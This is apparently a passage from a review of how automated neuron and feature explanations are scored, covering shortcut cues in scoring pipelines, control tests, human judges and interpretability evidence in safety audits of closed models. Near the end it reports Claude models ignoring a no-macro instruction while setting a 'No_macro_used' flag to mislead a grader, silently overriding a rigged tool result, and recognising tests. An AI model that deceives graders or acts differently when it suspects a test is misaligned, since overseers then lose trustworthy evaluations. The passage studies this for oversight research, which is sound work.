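The audit found another fault in delphi. According to the documentation for EleutherAI's *Delphi* (2024), the library divides a feature's texts into a training set, used to write the explanation, and a testing set, used to score it. Chen found that the code resets to the same seed before drawing each set, so 10 of each feature's 50 test examples had also been used to write the explanation. This would raise the score of an explanation that merely describes the examples it was written from. The gain may be modest. If the scorer's success on a fifth of the activating texts rose from 75% to 100%, balanced accuracy would rise by 0.025. The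 audit didn't measure the effect.

### Knowing the texts but not the tokens

The third cue affects OpenAI's simulation score, which pools the tokens of five top-activating and five random excerpts into one correlation. Chen tested a rule on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons that predicts 1 for every token in the first five excerpts in OpenAI's file and 0 for every token in the rest. The rule averaged 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions, and did better on 287 neurons. This rule, too, was chosen after the fact.

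How can a rule get a positive correlation with no idea which tokens fire? Take two texts of four tokens each. The activations are 0, 8, 0, 0 in the first and all zero in the second, so the averages are 2 and 0, and the overall mean is 1. A predictor that knows only the averages predicts 2 for every token of the first text and 0 for every token of the second. The real values differ from the mean by −1, 7, −1, −1 in the first text and by −1 throughout the second. The predictions differ from it by 1 throughout the first text and −1 throughout the second. The products add up to 8, and the squared deviations to 56 for the real values and 8 for the predictions:

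$$r = \frac{8}{\sqrt{56 \times 8}} \approx 0.38$$

Of the 56 units of variation in the real activations, 8 lie between the texts and 48 lie within the first one. The score of the averages-only predictor is the square root of the share that lies between texts. In general, let $m_s$ be the average activation in text $s$, $n_s$ its number of tokens, $m$ the overall mean, and $V$ the total of the squared deviations of all tokens (56 in the example). The score is then

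$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_s n_s\,(m_s - m)^2}$$

A predictor that gives every token in a text the same value can score at most $\eta$. Top-and-random sampling makes $\eta$ large because half of the texts are chosen for their high activations. If a neuron fires equally strongly on six of the 64 tokens in each top excerpt and nowhere else, $\eta$ is about 0.22, and the rule about the first five excerpts scores exactly $\eta$. Over the 400 real neurons, $\eta$ averaged 0.288.

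Any simulation score can be split in the same way:

$$r = \underbrace{r_w\sqrt{1-\eta^2}\sqrt{1-\hat{\eta}^2}}_{\text{within texts}} + \underbrace{r_b\,\eta\,\hat{\eta}}_{\text{between texts}}$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation between the real and predicted values after subtracting each text's average from both, $r_b$ is the correlation between the texts' real and predicted averages, and $\hat{\eta}$ is $\eta$ computed from the predictions. The first term is higher when the predictions pick out the right tokens within a text, and the second is higher when they pick out the right texts.

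GPT-4's score of 0.160 still has some value. GPT-4 never saw the order of the excerpts, so it can't have used the rule, and its predictions had an average within-text correlation of 0.143. Picking the right texts is also a fair use of an explanation. If a neuron responds to baseball, a good explanation should raise the predictions on a match report. But we can't tell from the pooled score whether an explanation does more than that. This weakness is separate from the one Oikarinen and colleagues found in their label tests, where the same sampling made correlation insensitive to explanations that were too broad.

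The split also matters when comparing scorers. Chen gave GPT-4's explanations for the 400 neurons to Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers instead of writing text. Jev averaged 0.197, which was 0.037 higher than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that lead came from differences between texts and only 0.010 from differences within them, and Jev had no lead in rank correlation. Someone who saw only the two pooled scores would probably have concluded that Jev was better at predicting which tokens activate a neuron.

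### Whether the scorers used the cues

A language model may not have used a shortcut to get its score, even if the shortcut would produce the same score. The centre rule works because its author knows how the items were made. A scorer that judges items from a prompt gets no feedback on its answers and has no obvious way to discover the rule.

The best direct evidence on whether the scorers used the centre cue comes from items where the cue points to the wrong answer. The stored runs for another 50 features include only 16 such items for each of three scorers. Eleven were activating texts with no mark in the middle. A scorer following the cue would have rejected them, but Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash each accepted nine and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted ten. The other five were non-activating texts with a mark in the middle, and all three scorers rejected all five. These results show little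 sign that the scorers used the cue, though 16 items can't rule out a weak influence.

The number of marks is harder to rule out as an influence on the scores. Each scorer tended to do better on features where the count rule also did better, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. Many scattered marks may look random to a language model and make it more likely to answer no. Alternatively, features that fire sharply on one or two tokens may be easier both to explain and to identify by counting. The ordinary correlations were lower and indistinguishable from zero, and Chen leaves the question open.

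A better check would be to rerun Neuronpedia's scorers on the same items with random explanations. A scorer that relies on the marks should do well whatever the explanation, so the results would show how much the scorers depend on the marks.

Training a scorer on such data is riskier because the scorer is then given the right answers. Chen trained a small model on the stored texts of 360 features to predict which tokens activate each feature. It scored 0.526 on 100 other features. The same kind of model, trained with the explanations left blank, scored 0.438, or 83% as much. The first model's score fell to 0.193 on ordinary, uncropped text.

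The 0.438 may not come entirely from the crop, because the model still had the text and could have learned which kinds of token tend to activate features in general. The first model made some use of its explanations, since it kept only 31% of its score when given explanations of other features. With a blank explanation it kept 12%, well below the 50% that the audit had set in advance as the sign of a shortcut, though its training included no blank explanations. Transluce and others train their own scorers, which the audit didn't examine, so it is worth checking where the peak falls in their training texts.

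### Real and shuffled explanations

If a scorer does just as well with another feature's explanation, it isn't using the explanation. EleutherAI used random explanations as a baseline in 2024, and Chen later combined this control with new texts that had no position cue.

The first attempt at such texts failed because joining four stored snippets into a longer passage only moved the peaks to the middle of each snippet. A rule given the snippet boundaries scored 0.496, and Jev, reading the explanations, scored 0.476.

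The second attempt used 64-token windows cut from ordinary web text. Each of 49 features normally had five windows with the peak at a random position and five random windows. The best single position for all features, picked with hindsight, now scored only 0.015.

Anyone repeating this has to put GPT-2's start-of-text marker before the text. Without it, the first ordinary token takes on extremely large internal values, and most of the SAE's activation falls on that token (a median of 84%). When Chen recomputed the activations on Neuronpedia's stored texts, the median correlation with the published values was 0.978 with the marker and 0.082 without it.

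The table gives average simulation scores with real and shuffled explanations.

| Scorer and test texts | Real explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, 49 GPT-2 small features, new windows | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, the same features and windows | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| Jev, 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, OpenAI's excerpts | 0.197 | 0.017 |

Of Jev's score of 0.331 on the new windows, 0.285 came from within texts and 0.045 from between them. The explanations therefore helped Jev find the right tokens, and neither the crop nor the choice of texts can account for this. This is the audit's strongest evidence in favour of automated explanations, but the score is still modest, accounting for about 11% of the variation in the activations.

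Llama's result is weaker. It clearly beats its shuffled control, but it does not beat the 0.171 scored by a predictor that uses the real activations to choose the best position for each feature. That is a strict comparison, because no real scorer has access to the activations. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats every explanation-free rule on the same items and if shuffling lowers it to the level of those rules or below. A scorer that passes is certainly using the explanation, but one that fails may be using it too, as GPT-4 probably was when it scored below a rule based on an order it was not shown. The shuffled control is a fairer test of such scorers.

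The control with shuffled explanations can also reveal a bad scorer. Two open models of the same general type as Jev scored 0.012 and 0.000 on the 400 neurons, no better than they did when the explanations were shuffled.

Jev is an awkward choice for an audit because TypeSafe AI, the company that sells it, hasn't disclosed its architecture or training data. Jev may have trained on OpenAI's neuron explanations, which have been public since 2023. This is less of a concern for the new windows because nobody had published their activations before. The open Llama model also shows the same pattern, at a lower level. Chen is the audit's sole author and reports no affiliation with TypeSafe AI or funding from it. Chen used AI assistants to write some of the code and draft the proofs, and plans to release the code on publication. Until then, others can check the rules against the public data but can't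 rerun the whole study.

The cues in fuzzing marks have a simpler remedy. For each non-activating text, copy the mark positions from a randomly chosen activating text of the same length. Any rule that looks only at the marks will then say yes to the same share $q$ of both groups, on average, and its balanced accuracy will be

$$\frac{1}{2}\big(q + (1 - q)\big) = \frac{1}{2}$$

Chen derived this remedy but didn't build or test such items.

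### Whether the cues change the ranking

Inflated scores matter less if the features keep the same ranking. Chen set a test for this in advance. For the 49 features, Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's stored texts should follow the centre rule's scores if the crop determines the ranking, and Jev's scores on the new windows if it doesn't. The rank correlation was 0.51 with the centre rule and 0.73 with the new windows. The crop is therefore related to the scores, but the test didn't show that it reorders the features.

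The test could have detected only a large effect. On artificial rankings, it detected harm every time only when the crop's weight in the mixture was at least 0.7. Chen warns that failing to show ranking harm does not mean there was none.

Jev's average fell from 0.478 on the stored texts to 0.331 on the new windows, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. The crop may not fully explain the drop, because the new windows are longer and half of them are random, compared with a fifth of the stored texts.

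Researchers also use scores to choose between explanations of the same feature. Neuronpedia had 105 explanations for these 49 features. For 36 of the features, the explanation that scored best on the stored texts also scored best on the new windows, compared with about 24 expected by chance. The disagreements on the other 13 don't prove that the crop is misleading, since two halves of the same set of texts disagreed about as often. Ten texts per feature are too few to choose reliably between explanations, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) likewise treats each new draw of examples as producing its own explanation and scores.

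Cropping probably affects comparisons between pipelines the most. Two explanations of one feature are scored on the same cropped texts, so they largely share any advantage from the crop. But if the texts for two SAEs are cropped differently, a difference in their scores could come from the cropping. Chen didn't test this case.

### Reports of gamed scores

Chen notes that people could use the shortcuts to inflate scores but reports no case of anyone doing so. The closest documented examples are in the comments on Neuronpedia, where users wrote their own explanations and tried to outscore GPT-4's. One complained about "GPT's incorrect answer, which scores more points". Another wrote that "the correct answer got a very low ranking". A third thought GPT-4's explanation missed something important and had been trying different phrasings to see if they scored better. One user who had written the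 top-scoring explanation for a unit considered someone else's better.

These comments are anecdotes, undated and separated from the units they describe, so nobody can check who was right, and people who lose to a machine may overrate their own answers. They do show users adjusting their wording to suit the scorer, a mild form of gaming, though none mentions marks or positions. One user's complaint that the top explanation was "accurate by overgeneralizing" fits a better-established problem, which is that simulation scoring penalizes overly broad explanations too little.

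In principle, an explainer model could also write misleading labels on purpose.

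## Tests with known answers and with human judges

Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so researchers can only check one score against another. If fuzzing and simulation disagree about an explanation, researchers have no independent way to tell which is wrong. Known-answer tests instead use units whose behaviour researchers have defined in advance. The explainer describes each unit without seeing its definition, and researchers compare the two. Human judges are the other common reference point, though they also make mistakes.

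### Neuron puzzles and FIND

OpenAI's neuron puzzles were an early test with known answers, but there were only 19 of them, according to *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023). If an explainer solves about half of them, its score has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the set could reveal only large differences between explainers.

FIND is a much larger set, with 2,275 functions. A thousand do calculations on numbers, another thousand edit strings of letters, and 275 imitate parts of a language model. Of those 275, the 200 "entity" functions are the most like neurons. Each takes a word and scores from 0 to 1 how closely it relates to a concept, such as road transport. Sixty of them respond to either of two concepts, to imitate polysemantic neurons. The other 75 language-model functions return facts, such as a country's capital, and some have exceptions built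 in.

An open language model, Vicuna-13B, computes the entity functions. Its hidden instructions tell it to answer 1 if the word relates to the concept and 0 otherwise. The output is

$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities it gives to the two answers. The road transport function returns 0.98 for "car", 0.41 for "bicycle", 0.13 for "train" and 0.001 for "airplane". GPT-4 tried these and other words and decided that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. That is close but slightly too broad, because it would include trains.

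The known answers are only as reliable as Vicuna. The functions returned 0.85 on average for words that people had associated with each function's concept, compared with 0.08 for words associated with other concepts. But the politics function averaged only 0.51 on words associated with politics, so an explainer could correctly describe what that function does and still be marked wrong.

A second copy of Vicuna, fine-tuned to grade descriptions, reads each one and picks the matching word from three. For example, the choices for Greek mythology could be "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU". Each function has ten such questions, and random guessing would get a third of them right. Schwettmann and colleagues compared three kinds of explainer. The first chose its own test words, the second received a fixed list of two related and eight unrelated words, and the third started from the list and then ran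 its own tests.

| Explainer | Own test words | Fixed list | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Assuming each description either settles the answer or leaves the grader guessing, GPT-4 described about a third of the entity functions when it chose its own words and about five-sixths when it had the list. Without the list, the models tended to start with everyday words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function for *The New York Times* or for arachnids. An agent investigating a real neuron will therefore probably need to start from some texts that activate it.

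Imprecise descriptions can score fairly well on this test. GPT-4's descriptions of the string functions scored 0.82, but when it wrote programs for the same functions, only 23% gave the right output on all ten test strings. Exact code is harder to write than a sentence, but the test's wrong options also come from randomly chosen functions, so a vague description is often enough to exclude them. A description can also omit an exception and still score well. If a function returns capitals except for countries in South America, only two of the ten questions concern the exception, and a description that leaves it out can still be enough to answer the other eight correctly.

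GPT-4's 0.89 is far above the average simulation score of about 0.15 for its explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that GPT-4 can usually name a concept when the unit has one and the examples show it. An entity function responds to single words, and its concept comes from a list of topics that already have names. A real neuron may depend on context, like the "days of the week" neuron that needs the word "on", or respond to something nobody has a name for. Schwettmann and colleagues accept this limit and describe FIND as a test of abilities that are necessary but not sufficient.

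Other artificial units have similar limits. Atkinson and Feucht describe a test by researchers mostly at Microsoft, who used units that measure how close a text's meaning is to a hidden phrase such as "contains sarcasm". The researchers' explainer recovered 88% of the phrases, and about 67% when they added noise to the units or restricted the texts it could search. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that even the lower figure is inflated, because the texts came from the same dataset as the phrases. A unit built from a phrase is also bound to have a short description.

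### Drawing the explanation

In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) took known answers from the output layer of real networks. In an image classifier, each output neuron stands for one category, such as "coffee mug", so its correct label is known. Oikarinen and colleagues relied on the same fact when they tested scoring formulas.

CoSy gives a neuron's explanation to an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, and compares the neuron's activations on the generated pictures with those on a control set of ordinary photographs. One score is the AUC, the share of pairs of one generated picture and one control photograph in which the generated picture activates the neuron more. The other is the difference between the average activations on the two sets, divided by the standard deviation of the activations on the control photographs.

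For 50 output neurons in each of four classifiers, the correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen labels had 0.44 to 0.49. Pictures generated from the correct label raised the average activation by 6 to 13 standard deviations, while those generated from a random label hardly changed it. The neurons responded similarly to generated and real pictures of the same category, though slightly more strongly to the generated ones.

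A random label is easy to catch, but an explanation that is too narrow, such as "poodle" for a neuron that responds to all dogs, could still score close to 1. CoSy's formulas are versions of inverse AUC and mean activation difference, both of which failed the missing-labels test.

Kopf and colleagues then applied CoSy to hidden neurons, whose correct labels are unknown. They compared three explanation methods on 50 neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six models. On ResNet-50, a common classifier, the average AUC was 0.96 for INVERT, 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.44 for MILAN. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses its explanations by AUC. MILAN often produces phrases such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or "nothing", which an image generator can't draw reliably. Kopf and colleagues argue that an explanation should be understandable to people anyway. That is a fair criticism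 of "nothing", but "white areas" could accurately describe a neuron in an early layer.

The success with output neurons shows that the test works for things a generator can draw, which include nearly all the categories of an image classifier. It therefore doesn't extend to every hidden neuron. Every method scored lower in earlier layers, which could be due to either the explanations or the generated pictures.

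*LINE* (2026), which presents an explainer for image models, still uses CoSy as a benchmark. LINE also generates pictures of candidate concepts while it looks for an explanation, so it chooses explanations using much the same kind of material that CoSy uses to test them.

### Paying people to label images

In the most common human study, raters see only a neuron's top examples, so the study measures only recall. Oikarinen and colleagues wanted people to help estimate the correlation over all inputs. Their raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw an explanation with 15 images at a time and selected the images that contained the concept it described. The researchers then compared these answers with the neuron's activations.

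A page of 15 images cost $0.06 per rater, so scoring one explanation with 90 images and two raters per image cost $0.72. The full study scored 1,000 explanations for $720, covering five explanation methods and 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. The team estimates that it would have cost $108,000 without their methods for choosing images and combining noisy answers. In their trials with five neurons, the estimated correlation was still off by an average of about 12% to 16% of its true value.

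The best method had an average correlation of only 0.19, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in the activations. Rating errors and the limit of one concept per explanation lower the correlation somewhat. The two methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because those methods use only the strongest activations and produce explanations that are too specific.

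The raters' answers depend on what they know. They can recognise a lizard but perhaps not a particular species, so the study may favour simple explanations over more precise ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest hiring experts for specialised subjects.

### Finding the odd one out

Paulo and Belrose test features without using explanations. They consider a feature interpretable if a person can tell its activating texts from others, even if no one can put the pattern into words. Their test adapts an older one in which people look for the word that doesn't belong in a list.

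The judge sees five texts of 32 tokens each. Four come from the same tenth of the feature's range of activations, so they activate it to a similar degree. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. Highlighting marks the active tokens in the four texts and randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. The feature's score is the share of intruders that the judge finds, and guessing would give 20%.

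Paulo and Belrose did the human test themselves, on 56 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a very small open language model. They identified 65% of the intruders, and 78% when the texts came from the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Each feature had about 10 to 20 trials, so the individual scores are rough. A score of 65% over 15 trials has a standard error of 12 percentage points.

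In another version of the test, all five texts activate the feature, but one does so at a different strength. If a feature had a single meaning and were either on or off, the judge could only guess. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a weakly activating text from among four very strong ones 51% of the time. The meaning of some features therefore changes with the strength of the activation, and a one-sentence explanation can easily miss this.

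This test can help identify why an explanation scores badly. If people easily find the intruders, the feature has a recognisable pattern, and the explainer or the scorer has probably failed. If they can't, a better explainer may not help.

But a judge might spot the intruder from its random highlighting, as can happen in fuzzing, without knowing what the feature does. Highlighting plausible tokens in the intruders would make the test harder.

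A feature also may not matter to the model even when the texts that activate it belong together. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT, annotators saw patterns in the top sentences for random directions about as often as in those for neurons, so random directions might do well on the intruder test too.

### Five medical experts

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, asked medical experts to predict activations from explanations. The researchers, who work at Doctolib, study search systems that match medical questions to passages from the literature. Such a system turns each text into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained SAEs on those lists. Each feature therefore has one activation per text rather than one per token.

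MedGemma, a small medical language model from Google, wrote the explanations. One describes a feature that reacts to texts about bone tissue, bone cells, and bone regeneration and remodelling. Five experts read such explanations, each paired with a passage, and rated whether the feature would activate on that passage, from 1 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely yes"). The test used 30 features and 30 passages, and half of the passages activated the feature they were paired with.

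The experts' average ratings correlated at 0.81 with the correct answers. Those averages classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly and missed three activating ones. With so few passages, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 74% to 97%. Averaging five opinions removes some individual mistakes, so a single doctor reading the explanations might do worse.

The choice of features limits the result much more. Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 at random from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores. The automated test for their main SAE covered 2,379 features, of which 60 are the top 2.5%. The study therefore shows that experts can use some of the best explanations, but not how well they can use an ordinary one. The automated test also left out weaker activations, because it counted a passage as activating only if the feature was among the 20 strongest in that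 passage, and as non-activating only if the feature wasn't active at all. If the experts' passages were chosen by the same rules, they were fairly clear cases too.

Across all scored features, MedGemma's predictions had an average correlation of 0.44 with the correct answers. The experts' correlation of 0.81 does not show that they are better judges than the model, because they saw only the top features, and their figure pools 30 features while the model's averages a separate correlation for each feature. Bouchacourt and Brison call the experts' result "encouraging independent human validation", though the experts were clinicians who work with Doctolib.

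The automated test also included an alternative to written explanations, a list of the words that best distinguish a feature's top texts from the rest. These lists, produced by a simple word-counting formula, did as well as MedGemma's sentences, with an average correlation of 0.44 for both. For many of these features, the sentence may add little beyond its keywords. The experts judged only the written explanations, so it is unknown whether they would have done as well with the lists.

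### Where people and models disagree

People and language models mostly agree about which features are easy to interpret. In the intruder test, human scores and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85. The human judges usually found more intruders than Claude did. Paulo and Belrose take this as a good sign because it suggests that Claude wasn't relying on patterns that people can't see.

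The agreement depends on using a capable model. Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of the intruders, and its scores correlated at 0.64 with the human scores. A fast method that only checks whether the texts have similar embeddings reached 0.48. The four larger models agreed with one another (0.85 to 0.91) slightly more than with people (0.77 to 0.84). The models may judge in similar ways, but the people also did far fewer trials, which makes their scores noisier and lowers the correlation.

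Oikarinen and colleagues compared their paid raters with SigLIP, a model that scores how well each image fits the explanation. The table shows average correlations with the neurons' activations. The human figures don't include any correction based on SigLIP's scores.

| Explanation method | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-50, people | ViT-B/16, SigLIP | ViT-B/16, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
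| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| INVERT | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| MAIA | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

For ViT-B/16, the methods ranked in the same order with SigLIP as with human judges. For ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect ranked fourth with SigLIP and second with human judges, though its lead over CLIP-Dissect was well within the margin of error. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the order as stable, which is true of the top method but less true of the others.

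SigLIP's score favours the winner, Linear Explanations, which uses SigLIP to find its explanations. The method's lead among human raters is therefore better evidence, though that lead is smaller on ResNet-50. SigLIP also influenced which images the raters saw, but weighting the images should correct for this on average. Two members of the team had developed the methods in the top two rows, so a replication by another group would be useful.

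Human judges can reveal when a model's score depends on that model's own tendencies, as SigLIP's partly does here. They are less useful for finding faults in the test items, because they usually judge the same items as the model. If those items include no near misses, neither human nor model scores will show that an explanation is too broad.

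## What outsiders can check about closed models

GPT-2, Gemma and Llama are free to download, so anyone can test explanations of their neurons and features. Claude and GPT-4 are closed, so outsiders depend on what the developers publish. This dependence matters more now that Anthropic uses descriptions of its models' internal activity as evidence in safety audits, for example to judge whether a model recognises that it is being tested.

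### What each level of access allows

To measure an explanation's precision, a tester has to run the model on new sentences. This requires the model's weights and, for a feature, the SAE as well.

| What the developer provides | What outsiders can test | What they can't test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the model and the SAE (GPT-2, Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope) | Precision and recall on any text, near misses, interventions, other explainers and scorers | Little, apart from questions about unpublished training data |
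| Activations, explanations and the scorer's answers for a fixed set of texts | Other scoring formulas, explanation-free rules, shuffled explanations | New sentences, interventions |
| A public browser of example texts (Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4) | Whether the displayed texts fit the label | Precision, near misses, interventions |
| Labels quoted in a paper or system card | Whether the conclusion follows from the label, and sometimes whether the released model behaves as described | The label itself |

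Stored activations are useful for outside checks. Chen found the cues in Neuronpedia's fuzzing runs and the weakness in OpenAI's pooled correlation mostly by analysing stored data.

If a feature browser shows a random sample of activating texts, and not only the strongest, readers can use it to roughly estimate a label's recall. They could also run a simple detection test by treating texts from other features' pages as non-activating, since most features fire on few texts. However, random non-activating texts seldom reveal that a label is too broad.

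### The features of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

The best-documented labels for a closed model come from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The Anthropic team trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves nearly 12 million that did.

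The paper first presents four features, labeled the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions, and transit infrastructure. The team picked them because they were easy to interpret and warned that they don't represent the rest. For each feature, Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activating texts from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). Texts that strongly activated a feature fit its label well, and texts that activated it weakly fit less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

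Templeton and colleagues call this property specificity. It corresponds to what Huang and colleagues call recall, because it is measured on texts where the feature fires. Templeton and colleagues didn't measure sensitivity, which corresponds to Huang and colleagues' precision, because they found it hard to generate text about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they ran the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the feature fired strongly each time. But that sentence is about as typical as a mention of the bridge can be. A passing reference in a travel story would be a harder test, and only Anthropic can run it.

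The team tested a feature for errors in code more extensively. It fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not on "turn rihgt" in English directions. It also fired on code that divides by zero. When the team set the feature to three times its maximum activation on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the error.

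These are good tests because they include a near miss and show that the feature affects the output. But Anthropic chose both the feature and the prompts. The team acknowledges that another result, in which the model rewrote the code without the bug, depends on details of the prompt. The steered values are also outside the feature's normal range.

The only evidence about ordinary features comes from random samples. Claude 3 Opus explained 100 randomly chosen features and 100 randomly chosen neurons, then used the explanations to predict their activations on new text. The features scored significantly higher. The procedure came from Anthropic's earlier work, which measured rank correlation on a mix of top-activating and random text, so it could easily have missed explanations that were too broad. The comparison with neurons is fairer than the absolute scores because the same procedure was used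 for both.

A sample of 100 can support a statement about the average feature, but it can't show that any particular label is right. This matters most for the features the paper connects with deception, power-seeking and other safety concerns. Templeton and colleagues caution against concluding much from the existence of these features, because a model that represents lies doesn't necessarily tell them.

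Anthropic published example texts for the features, with colours showing how strongly each token activated the feature. Besides the 20 strongest texts, readers can open a larger random sample of activations to judge how often the label fits. They can't run the SAE on their own sentences or repeat the steering. Templeton and colleagues explain that the model is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". For the same reasons, they left out the model's size and the units on some plots, and used a simplified tokenizer.

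OpenAI made a similar choice the following month. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes an SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4, and OpenAI published a browser with examples of what activates those features. It released SAEs only for open models, including GPT-2 small. Outsiders can therefore test OpenAI's method on GPT-2, but not its findings about GPT-4.

### Describing a whole activation

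A feature's label describes one unit across many texts. In May 2026, Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method for describing everything a model represents at one token in several short passages of English (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ (a long list of numbers from one layer) in place of a word in its prompt, and writes an explanation. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to produce $h$ again. If its answer is $\hat{h}$, training pushes both models to make the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ as small as possible. The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained:

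$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Suppose each activation is a single number, the real values are 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the reconstructions are 2, 3, 4 and 7. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared deviations from the average add up to 20, so the FVE is 0.9. The NLAs for three Claude models reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

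This objective does not require the explanation to be true, or even readable. To get readable English, the team first trains both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which is prompted to say what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text. This initial training alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. During the later training, a penalty keeps the wording from drifting too far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

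Precision and recall don't apply directly to these explanations, because an NLA describes a single activation and doesn't predict which other texts would produce it. The team instead used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge the explanations' statements about the input text, and many were false. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Statements about a text's general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training.

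The team recommends reading the explanations for themes and confirming important findings with other methods. But the check covers only statements about the text, and nobody can look up whether a statement about the model's reasoning is true.

### Descriptions as evidence in safety audits

Anthropic used NLA explanations and feature labels together when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, a user asked the model to use a code tool to compute a sum whose answer is 491. The auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and the NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool.

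The team checked this with an attribution graph, a diagram that estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. Features labelled as numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 on the tool's result. The graph supports the NLA's account only if those labels are right. Outsiders can't test the labels on other sums, and they can't rerun the conversation because Anthropic redacted the system prompt.

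A second case has better support. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. When one answered in Russian, the explanations had mentioned Russian well before the reply and before any plausible cue in the question. Anthropic therefore looked for training examples with a translated question and an untranslated answer, and found them. These examples are strong corroboration because they exist independently of the NLA. But outsiders don't have access to the training data or the early versions of the model.

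In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the NLA helped interpret a transcript in which the model was told not to use macros but used one anyway, and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". According to the explanations, the model saw the variable as a way to mislead a grader. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a similar finding from the training of Claude Opus 4.8, where researchers used NLAs to find cases in which the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. Readers can judge whether the interpretations of these selected transcripts are plausible, but they can't find out how often similar phrases appear in explanations of innocent behaviour.

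Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives more systematic evidence on whether Opus 4.6 recognises tests. It reports signs of recognition in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned being in a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on.

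These percentages depend on how the team counts. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, and had a language model grade the explanation for each token. One explanation that mentioned a test was enough to flag the transcript. If each explanation has a probability $p$ of being flagged, independently of the others, the probability for the transcript is

$$1 - (1-p)^{50}$$

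A grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of explanations would flag about 5% of transcripts, and one that wrongly flags 0.6% would flag 26%. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%, but this check is not precise enough to rule out such small error rates. The real conversations are better evidence, because the grader flagged few of them. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, both about designing evaluations.

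The team also tried to make the model more or less likely to suspect a test. Steering its activations towards "this is a test" raised the NLA measure on all six evaluations they used, and steering the opposite way lowered it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were within the margin of error.

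Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the NLA measure can show whether one condition produces more awareness of being tested than another, but a result of 20% doesn't mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it suspected a test. The team thinks this is because 50 tokens from a response of several thousand rarely include the passage where the model states its suspicion.

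### Identifying an activation without describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that good reconstruction shows only that the explanation contains enough information to identify the activation. The explanation may still be wrong about the activation's role.

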